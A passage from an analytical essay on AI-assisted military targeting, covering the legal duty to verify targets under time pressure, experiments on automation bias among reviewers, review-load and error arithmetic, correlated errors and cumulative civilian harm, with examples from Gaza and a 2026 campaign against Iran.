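The duty to verify a target extends only to what is feasible. A 1996 treaty text on mines and booby traps defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Time pressure can therefore reduce what the law requires, but it does not remove the duty to verify. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) that a person's approval alone does not fulfil that duty.

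Human Rights Watch argued in 2026 that an attacker should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. On this view, an armed force that chooses an AI-enabled method with less time for checks remains responsible for the checks it failed to make. Human Rights Watch cites academic work for this point but no court ruling, so the argument is better treated as an interpretation than as settled law.

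The main difficulty is the phrase "at the time". Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, explain that the law judges commanders by what was reasonable given the information they had, not by how the attack turned out. They trace this standard to the Nuremberg case of the German general Lothar Rendulic. The judges found that the destruction he ordered was not criminal, because he had relied on his judgment of the situation as he knew it. A defender of the 20-second check could similarly argue that an officer with 20 seconds and a recording of a voice cannot practicably do much more than listen to it.

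But the duty also falls on the people who plan attacks, and whoever set the review procedure had more than 20 seconds to decide. They could have required longer checks, assigned more analysts or approved fewer targets. If the relevant time includes when someone chose the pace, Human Rights Watch's conclusion follows from the existing definition of "feasible" without a new rule. This seems the better reading, because otherwise an armed force could reduce its legal duties by giving its reviewers less time.

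Haste can sometimes be excused even when the attacker chose it. Almost every attack is voluntary in some sense, and an army that strikes before an enemy unit disperses has a good military reason to hurry. Asking what the attacker would have lost by waiting is more workable than rejecting every such excuse. If the launcher truck from the earlier example is about to fire, ten more minutes of checks could allow its rockets to hit a town. Watching the warehouse for another day would usually risk much less, unless the enemy was about to move the rockets.

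If the anonymous officers are right, there was time to review most of Lavender's targets before a strike. A man might be at home for only one night, so the chance to strike him there could be brief. But once the software had marked him, an analyst could have examined whether he was a militant without waiting for him to come home. One source in the Gospel investigation also described strikes based on a rough phone location, often to save the little extra work of finding a more precise one.

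The best defence of the short check is that militants who survive can go on to kill Israelis, and that no army has enough analysts to investigate tens of thousands of people one by one. This is fairly persuasive for members of a unit preparing an attack, but much less so for junior men at home, whom the sources considered so unimportant that the army did not want to use guided bombs on them. A shortage of analysts is also a reason to strike fewer people.

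In the comments under Elliott's article, Elliott and Cox, a former military lawyer, disagreed about how urgent the situation was. Cox objected that a lawyer does not have to review every file. Cox also said that soldiers use a shortened estimate of civilian harm for short-notice targets and need no formal estimate when defending troops, although the law of war still applies. Elliott accepted that urgent situations justify quicker procedures but pointed out that Israel had no ground troops in Gaza on 8 October. The main threat to its forces was rockets, and Elliott found it hard to believe that all 3,600 targets were active launch sites.

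### The case for speed

Missile defence is the clearest case in which slowing down would be wrong. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 15 kilometres away will arrive in 50 seconds. Once the crew and the software have detected it, identified it and aimed the gun, almost no time is left to deliberate. The captain therefore has to deliberate before switching the gun to automatic. Deliberating only in advance is acceptable for a gun that defends a crew against missiles, but not when the targets are a list of people in their homes.

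Fleeting targets on land, such as the launcher truck, are harder. AI can combine existing sensor data much faster than people can and, as Trabucco and Larsen note, it does not get tired or emotional. Describing the period after 7 October, when everyone in the unit had lost people, B. expressed more trust in a statistical system than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since a grieving reviewer might judge badly even with plenty of time. However, a system without emotions will still select the wrong man if it is scoring the wrong man's phone. The stronger argument for AI is that it can speed up the check itself, for instance by alerting the operator that a school bus has just stopped beside the launcher.

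The enemy may also be faster. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2026), a national security publication, argues that a side that waits for human decisions could lose to one that lets machines complete the whole cycle. Its best evidence comes from cyber operations. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits for a person to review every repair may be too late. The piece treats lethal force as a harder case and criticizes quick sign-offs on target lists, which take time without making anyone safer. An armed force should slow down or narrow the task until people can really review it. Otherwise, it should admit that the system is effectively deciding and regulate it accordingly.

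This argument is strongest when two sides are racing to do the same thing, such as finding and destroying each other's artillery. The British Army had such a war in mind in 2025 when it tested ASGARD, a prototype targeting network, during a NATO exercise in Estonia. Human Rights Watch notes that officials presented it as a way to cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. In such a war, inherent and induced scarcity are harder to tell apart, because each army experiences the pace as imposed by the enemy although both create it. Neither can safely slow down alone, which is why Amoroso and colleagues want states to restrain the race itself. A militant asleep at home is not racing the analyst who is checking his file, so the enemy's speed does little to justify the haste that the sources describe in Gaza.

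The most attractive argument is that AI gives people more time to think. The IDF says in its statement that technology organises the information so that people can concentrate on assessment, verification and decisions. Nothing about the software rules this out. Trabucco and Larsen think commanders might even come to expect near-certainty from AI and become too cautious, with lawyers and analysts repeating each other's checks.

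But an hour saved on sorting intercepted calls can go to a longer look at one doubtful target or to several more targets. In nuclear early warning, the missile's flight time limits the time available, so any minute that staff save after checking the alarm gives the leader another minute to decide. In a bombing campaign, commanders set the time limit themselves and can shorten it as fast as the software improves. The IDF could support its claim by publishing figures showing that analysts spent longer on each target after Gospel arrived than before. In his account, Kochavi mentions only that the new division produced more targets.

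## Why reviewers defer to machine recommendations

Extra time improves a review only if the reviewer uses it to question the software. The staff checking Lavender's targets reportedly stopped doing so once they trusted it. Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on the wrong man, which researchers call an error of commission. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an analyst might study the trucks that the software marked with yellow boxes and overlook the unmarked school bus beside them.

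Deferring to a machine is sometimes the right choice. Suppose a reviewer sorting vehicles into military and civilian is right 70% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 vehicles, the software will be right and the reviewer wrong about 27, and the reviewer will be right and the software wrong about 7. When they disagree, the reviewer should usually defer. But if the software is right only half the time, those numbers become 15 and 35, and deferring is usually wrong. The screen may look the same in both cases. To defer sensibly, reviewers need to know how accurate the software is on this kind of target and make their own judgment to compare with its answer.

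### How a recommendation shapes the check

The recommendation itself can weaken that separate judgment. Amoroso and colleagues describe anchoring, in which people's later estimates stay close to the first figure or answer they were given. A clerk who read a man's file without a score might conclude that the man could be either a militant or a militant's cousin. A clerk who saw a high score first would instead ask whether anything in the file was strong enough to overturn it.

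People also tend to build the best story they can from the facts in front of them and seldom ask which facts are missing. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this "what you see is all there is." The clerk's screen might show calls to a known militant but not that the phone changed hands last week. The clerk can approve the name using only what is on the screen, but rejecting it requires imagining another explanation and looking for evidence.

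Sometimes the software filters out the alternatives before the commander sees them, so the commander may not know that there was a choice. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defence and strategy, distinguishes this from classic automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. Being more sceptical about the software's list would not help much when the other options are missing from it.

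A heavy workload makes reviewers more likely to defer. Under pressure, people rely more on fast, automatic judgments and are less likely to stop and correct them. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 article about pilots who supervise armed drones, gives the hypothetical example of a pilot who receives a list of targets in the middle of a fight and misses that one of them is a civilian aircraft. The mistake is plausible because the pilot is also flying a jet while checking the list.

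Reviewers' place in a hierarchy also encourages them to defer. Amoroso and colleagues point out that subordinates copy superiors who trust the system, and that the blame for mistakes is unequal. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the system will probably be blamed personally, but one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the system. Suppose a reviewer expects ten times as much blame for wrongly rejecting a target as for wrongly approving one. To minimise the expected blame, the reviewer should approve every target unless at least 91% sure that the recommendation is wrong. Better training in spotting the machine's errors would change little, because this reviewer may already see them.

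A person who shares a decision with a machine may feel less responsible if it goes badly, and so may take less care over it. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, calls this "moral buffering", an idea taken from a 2006 article by the engineer Mary Cummings.

These pressures do not always lead reviewers to accept the machine's recommendation. People generally blame others less for failing to prevent harm than for causing it, which should make a reviewer more reluctant to approve a strike. But much depends on which decision the office treats as normal, and where superiors count approved targets, reviewers have to explain their rejections rather than their approvals.

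### Experiments in which people gave way

Experiments have shown that people will adopt a machine's answer to a question they cannot answer themselves. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 study, participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist. Almost nobody chose person C. Researchers told a second group that an AI had identified C, and 35% of that group chose C. Their reasons included the belief that advanced AI cannot be wrong.

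In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people more reason to resist a machine's advice. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online, and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

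The robot's advice was random. Even so, when it disagreed with participants, they reversed their answer in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident in it, although the agreement was not evidence that they were right. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants reversed their answer in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed its answer in a text box.

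This is strong evidence that people can give up correct judgments on bad advice, but the task was unusually favourable to the robot. Participants had only a glimpse to go on, could not check their answers, and never learned whether they had been right. Their initial confidence averaged only about 55 out of 100, and those who kept their answers had been considerably more confident at the start than those who switched. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show that people defer to machines more than they would to a colleague.

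*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared the influence of a robot's advice with that of a human's. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to the reverse. Sacrificing the civilians led to fewer deaths overall. When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human.

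The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from having a second chance to think. Still, the cadets were judging how many civilian lives to trade for soldiers' lives, much as a commander does when assessing proportionality, and many of their judgments changed with the latest advice. A person influenced the cadets about as much as a robot did.

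### Experiments in which people resisted

Other recent experiments with military participants found much less deference. One of them used a task from an earlier study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn of 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

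*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation, and they could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds, all the features they needed were visible.

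When the AI was wrong in these easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to its answer and civilians had an 18% chance, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, may explain the gap. This is plausible, but the experiment did not assign anyone to training. The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and participants' background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for whether they were cadets or civilians. General military training, the selection of cadets or the later date could explain the result just as well.

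The study also reports that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's good advice, is far more common than automation bias. The published counts make this conclusion doubtful. They appear to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those. If so, the study counted nearly nine in ten correct recommendations as rejected, when most cadets had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

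Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee watched 12 video clips through the sight of a remote-controlled gun and decided whether to shoot a stranger who was approaching or walking past a friendly soldier. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software produces, and some labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right choice.

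The trainees' mistakes make this result less reassuring. In one set of clips, they chose wrongly much more often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, which means they shot people who posed no threat. Correct labels could have helped them but produced no measurable improvement. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

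The study closest to the Gaza reviews is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a replica of a real targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In an essay on the results, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for assuming it without testing.

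That criticism is fair, and the sample is far larger and more relevant than most. But the finding compares trust in software with trust in human analysts. A reviewer could trust software less than a colleague and still approve too many of the bad targets it recommends, particularly if the reviewer trusts colleagues too much. Participants also knew they were in a study, and a commenter on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, wondered whether this had made them more careful.

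Senior officers also express more caution about AI than the rubber-stamp picture suggests. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems with different features. The officers trusted systems more if they were precise, served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and were subject to international oversight. But these are survey answers, and a tired officer with a long list to review may act differently.

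Participants' ability to check the machine's recommendation seems to explain much of the difference between these experiments. The West Point cadets could compare the wings with a guide and the Australian trainees could look at the person's hands, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. This ability does not explain the Israeli result, where participants had to rely on intelligence that others had gathered. The prospect of killing many civilians may have made them more demanding of an unfamiliar source.

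### Too much trust and too little

Air defence crews have both trusted machines that were wrong and rejected machines that were right. In the two friendly-fire incidents in Bode's study of air defence, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American jet in 2003, killing three airmen, after the system mistook each aircraft for a missile. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment. Telling crews to trust the machine less might have saved the jets in Iraq, but it would have been the wrong advice for the Vincennes crew.

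A person and a machine can do worse together than the better of the two would alone, as a 2024 study by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by Lushenko, found. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, participants were right 72% of the time before the robot spoke, but their final accuracy was only about 63%, averaged over the cases in which it agreed and disagreed.

As Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, adding a person doesn't automatically make a system safer. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But a launch has one clear goal, and engineers can test repeatedly whether the computer achieves it. It is much harder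 to establish whether a man on a target list was a militant, so commanders seldom have comparable evidence that they should not override the software.

### What helps reviewers judge better

A popular proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This should reduce anchoring, but it is not enough on its own. Holbrook's participants all answered first, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which overtrust was reduced by techniques that make people think more analytically, such as requiring them to think before the advice appears or showing it only on request. But people planning a meal can reason about the ingredients, while a reviewer who sees only a name and a score would have little to think about during the pause.

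Explaining recommendations to reviewers has had mixed results. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information about the software's recommendation eliminated the gap between trust in software and in human officers, and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But closing the gap means only that people accepted the software's targets about as readily as an officer's, which is an improvement if the targets are good. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs made users engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

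The kind of explanation therefore matters. According to another commenter's summary on Schneier's blog, the second Israeli experiment showed participants three pieces of source data. An intercepted call is more useful to a reviewer than a sentence describing how the software weighs phone calls, because the reviewer can check the call against other intelligence. A third commenter, who described past work with intelligence analysts, raised the harder problem that reviewers who see some of the inputs cannot tell whether the system has left out others.

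Simple warnings do not reliably produce the right amount of trust. Holbrook's robot told participants that it could make mistakes, and they followed it anyway. The Australian researchers warned trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may be why the trainees made so little use of the correct ones. Telling reviewers that a system sometimes makes mistakes does not help them judge whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

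Information about reliability can also mislead. At West Point, the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing tests, but they randomised whether the advice was correct, so the "well-tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the advisers described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to the description. An armed force that tells reviewers a system is well tested will probably get the same response, whether or not the tests covered the targets they are reviewing.

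Experience with a system does not replace training. In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. They also showed the same bias on ambiguous images. An analyst who has used a flawed system for a year may have learned its errors and so fail to notice them when reviewing its recommendations.

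### From the laboratory to combat

The West Point and Holbrook experiments probably understate the danger that reviewers will miss rare errors, because the advice was random and participants met many errors. Reviewers using an operational system that is right nine times out of ten would see a long run of good recommendations between bad ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore reduce the number of bad recommendations while making reviewers worse at catching those that remain.

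Combat differs from the laboratory in other ways, some of which may make reviewers less likely to defer to the machine. Real civilian deaths may make them more careful than simulated ones do. Professional analysts may also know a neighbourhood or a militant group far better than any cadet knows aircraft silhouettes. But they can be exhausted, angry or grieving, and they may make the same decision dozens of times a day. None of the experiments included pressure from a superior to produce more targets.

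The experiments also study individuals, whereas an armed force can require its reviewers to defer. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds in Gaza were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. That would partly clear the reviewers of automation bias, but it would mean that their commanders had decided to trust the system. A reviewer told to approve any name above a certain score may suspect that a man does not belong on the list and still have no authority to remove him.

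## What large numbers of targets do to review and error

Even a reviewer who has the authority to remove a name needs time to find a reason for removing it. The time a whole list takes is simple arithmetic:

review load = nominations × minutes per nomination

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets. At 20 minutes each, the review takes 333 person-hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 people. At 20 seconds each, the pace officer B. described for Lavender, it takes under 6 hours, so one person can finish the list in a day. A commander who needs the review done in a day but has fewer than 42 reviewers must either cut the list or spend less than 20 minutes on each target.

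Another formula estimates how many mistakes get through:

wrong approvals = nominations × share wrong × share of errors missed

Staff reportedly found that about 10% of Lavender's nominations were wrong. At that rate, 100 of the 1,000 nominations would be wrong, and reviewers who missed half of these errors would approve 50 wrong targets. The 50% miss rate is illustrative, since armed forces rarely publish how many bad nominations their reviewers catch.

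Shorter reviews probably miss more errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and 20-minute reviews miss 20% of those errors while 20-second checks miss 80%. The longer reviews then let through 20 wrong targets instead of 80, but take 328 more hours. That is about five and a half hours of an analyst's time for each wrong approval avoided, which seems worthwhile when the mistake could kill a family. The calculation leaves out the genuine targets that reviewers wrongly reject, which a commander would also care about.

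### What the published figures count

The largest public figures come from the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Israel struck over 750 more. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, the American targets came from a list that US Central Command had kept for a long time, so staff may have reviewed many of them months or years earlier. The American figure therefore measures how fast the force could strike, but is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reviewing each target. Information reviewed that early can also be out of date by the time of the strike.

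After the tenth day, American forces struck 300 to 500 targets a day. This later pace is a better test of review because more of the targets were probably new. CSIS attributes the pace to aircraft maintenance and tired crews, and thinks the original list was probably running out, since new targets take time to develop. At 400 targets a day, 20-minute reviews would occupy about 17 people working eight-hour shifts. A large command could manage that, so we can't conclude from the number of strikes alone that the reviews were short.

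The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck during the 38-day campaign, about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The count does not include how many targets the software nominated or how many of its nominations people rejected. Sources told the Washington Post that Maven "suggested hundreds of targets" and ranked them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. In sworn testimony, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with enabling strikes on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, as eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports. "Enabling" a strike could mean anything from proposing the target to finding an available aircraft.

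Maven's usage figures are an even less direct measure of the number of targets. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that use rose during the campaign by 38% from month to month on unclassified networks and by 89% on classified ones. Peak daily use of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, rose by 4,425%, to about 20 billion. An officer can use many tokens to summarize a thousand pages of intelligence without nominating a target.

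Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools can cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans will always make the final decisions. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* does not specify which processes he meant. CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven, and cites an anonymous official's estimate that language models make targeting another five times faster. None of these figures measures how many errors reviewers caught.

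The comparison of 20 people using Maven with an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000 comes from the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) based its account on interviews and a visit to one exercise. The comparison measures efficiency, and because the units fired at practice targets, it cannot show how often the smaller team would mistake a civilian for a fighter. Army leaders hope that firing units will one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, if nobody did anything else.

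ASGARD, the British prototype, is meant to cut the time from detection to strike from hours or days to minutes. Officials presented it as a way to reach their goal of doubling the army's lethality. According to Human Rights Watch, the prototype reached its exercise in Estonia about four months after the ministry awarded the contract. The shorter time to strike does not show how many targets a unit could properly review in a day.

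### One person and many drones

One person supervising many drones has to review them all at the same time. If each drone needs ten seconds of attention a minute, a person can supervise six, with no time left for surprises. With 25 drones, each gets 2.4 seconds a minute. American civil rules allow a pilot to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. *GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising teams of aircraft, links this limit to the attention that direct control demands. One person cannot choose routes, prevent collisions, assign objectives and restore radio links for a whole team before the situation changes again.

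The solution is to have software operate the individual robots while a person directs the mission. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. At an American military exercise in 2021, two trained commanders worked in shifts, each directing a swarm of ground robots and drones through a virtual-reality headset. They gave orders such as "surveil this building", and software could choose which robots to send. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload 12,181 times and classified only 3.2% of those estimates as overload.

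However, the exercise removed the hardest part of targeting, which is telling fighters from civilians. Coded tags represented hostile fighters and non-combatants, and a robot that read a tag looked up its meaning in a table. The result shows that one person can direct more than 100 robots around a town, but not that the same person could judge whether the people those robots found were civilians.

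The number of robots one person can supervise depends on the task, the display and how the robots behave, so there is no general limit. Sudden changes in the number also matter. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones and named the colour of one that vanished. Adding two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. Software would do most of this monitoring in practice, so the experiment is better evidence about divided attention than about combat.

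Ukrainian units already have one operator control several drones, partly because they are short of people. The headline example in *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) is a whole raid carried out by a single operator. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (The Straits Times) describes a smaller swarm, in which an operator finds a target with a scout drone and two bombers then attack it automatically. The head of Swarmer, the company behind that system, says the technology is not yet reliable enough to decide whether a target is relevant (blue News, *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones*, 2026).

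Staggering drones' arrivals can give the operator more time for each target. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly themselves along separate routes. The operator switches between them with a click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. Suppose five armed drones worked this way and each needed three minutes of attention before an attack. If they arrived three minutes apart, the operator could give each target the full three minutes. If they arrived together to overwhelm the enemy's defences, the operator would have to split three minutes among five targets, leaving 36 seconds for each.

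### Errors that repeat across targets

An average error rate is misleading if the errors share a cause. A database that still lists a building as a barracks years after it became a clinic might also be out of date about dozens of other buildings. A model that confuses water tankers with fuel trucks will repeat the mistake wherever there are water tankers. Bad weather can affect every detection in an area. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy overall and below 30% in poor conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has probably improved since, but bad weather would still affect many targets at once.

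Statistics can show how much this matters. For a list of n targets, each with a probability p of being wrong, the typical distance of the number of errors from its average is

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

where r is the correlation between any two errors. With 1,000 targets and a 10% error rate, the average is 100 wrong targets. If the errors are independent, r is zero and the standard deviation is about 9, so almost every list will contain between 70 and 130 errors. If r is only 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 68. One list might then contain 30 errors and another 200. Staff who audited the first list would have a poor guide to the second.

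Reviewers also catch fewer errors when they rely on the same faulty source that caused them. Suppose that 40 of the 100 errors come from an outdated database and that reviewers check targets against the same database. They will miss all 40, plus half of the other 60, and approve 70 wrong targets instead of 50. A second reviewer who independently misses half of the other errors would reduce those from 30 to 15, but the 40 database errors would remain, so 55 wrong targets would still get through. Adding one reviewer with a recent photograph could help more than adding several who use the old database, because the photograph could reveal some of those 40 errors.

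A second AI model may not be an independent check either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. One possible reason is overlapping training data. Another, raised in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), is that some questions are simply hard. In either case, a second model that fails on the same cases as the first is a poor check on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a useful test by measuring how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Nobody seems to have published such a test for targeting software.

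Independent evaluators can be worth having even if each is somewhat less accurate. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off, because its failures coincide. The paper also cites research on equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. An armed force could use such disagreements to decide which target nominations need a longer look.

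A single correction can fix many repeated errors, but only if somebody notices the fault in time. Marijan worries in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that faster decisions let mistakes spread faster. At 1,000 strikes a day, a fault that staff discover after six hours could already have affected some of the 250 strikes carried out in that time.

### Harm that no single strike reveals

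Lawyers usually assess proportionality one attack at a time. Suppose planners expect each of 1,000 strikes to kill two civilians, and a commander reasonably decides in every case that the military advantage justifies those deaths. The campaign will kill about 2,000 civilians, and perhaps nobody has decided whether its aims justify that number. Rare disasters also add up. If each strike has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a crowded shelter, 13,000 strikes should hit about 13, though the risk may seem remote to the officer approving any one strike.

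Some harm also depends on how the strikes combine. Suppose ten substations supply both military bases and a city. Losing any one of them would leave the hospitals with power, so ten assessments might each find little harm to civilians. Losing all ten would cut power to the hospitals and the water pumps. If the attacks were weeks apart, the later assessments should take account of the earlier damage. But if ten teams approved them on the same morning, each team might be using a map that showed the other nine substations still working.

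*The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, 2025) includes cumulative harm among the subjects for legal reform. One possible reform would keep the test for each attack and add a second that weighs the expected harm of the whole campaign against its strategic aims. Planners would find the total harm hard to predict, and a commander might treat an approved total as permission to cause that much harm. Still, the commander who sets the objectives is much better placed to consider the total than the officer who approves the 400th target.

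### When better accuracy still means more harm

AI could make each strike less harmful. Stanley argues that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites an argument that the legal duty of constant care includes trying to use technology such as AI to give planners more information. It also notes an Air Force finding that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021. If better tools would have shown who was there, refusing to use them would be hard to defend.

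AI can also free up time for review. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts once spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could handle ten times as many targets and still spend about three times as long analysing each one.

That benefit disappears if the armed force also cuts the staff. If Cukor's rough figure applies to the Iraq war cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people doing only analysis. A cell of 20 would have only a third of that capacity, even if Maven did all the gathering. CSET, the research centre that published Probasco's study, maintains that similar tools could save time and staff in other military processes while preserving quality and human judgment. That is possible, but the quality of the judgments needs to be measured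 separately.

The formula for wrong approvals shows how a more accurate system can still produce more mistakes. All the numbers here are hypothetical:

| Situation | Nominations | Share wrong | Share of errors missed | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 20% | 25% | 5 |
| Better accuracy, same volume | 100 | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Better accuracy, ten times the volume | 1,000 | 10% | 25% | 25 |
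| Ten times the volume and rushed reviews | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |

The software halves the number of wrong approvals if the volume stays the same, but if the volume rises tenfold, wrong approvals rise fivefold even though the risk per nomination has halved. If the extra work also makes reviewers miss errors twice as often, the risk per nomination returns to its old level and the total is ten times the original. To keep the total at 5, the armed force would have to reduce the share of nominations that are wrong to 2% without letting the reviews get worse.

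The same reasoning applies to lawful strikes. If the average strike kills one civilian instead of two but the number of strikes rises from 100 to 1,000, civilian deaths rise from 200 to 1,000. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* asks why civilian harm remains so high if these systems are more precise. The larger number of strikes is one possible answer, so a high death toll alone does not disprove a claim of better accuracy.

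The strongest reply is that AI targeting should be compared with what the armed force would have done without it. If the force would have struck the same 1,000 targets on worse intelligence, the better accuracy saves lives. A more intense campaign might also end a war sooner, though this is hard to establish even afterwards. Much therefore depends on whether the software causes extra strikes. In Iran, crews and aircraft also limited the pace of strikes, so faster targeting would not always have meant more bombing. In Gaza in 2014, the main limit was reportedly a shortage of targets, and software could have ended that shortage.

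## Why context and intended use multiply the problem

An error rate, such as the 10% that staff reportedly found for Lavender, applies to the conditions in which it was measured. If an armed force uses the same software in another country or for another purpose, the rate can change, and the people who review the software's nominations may see no sign of the change.

### What a test result covers

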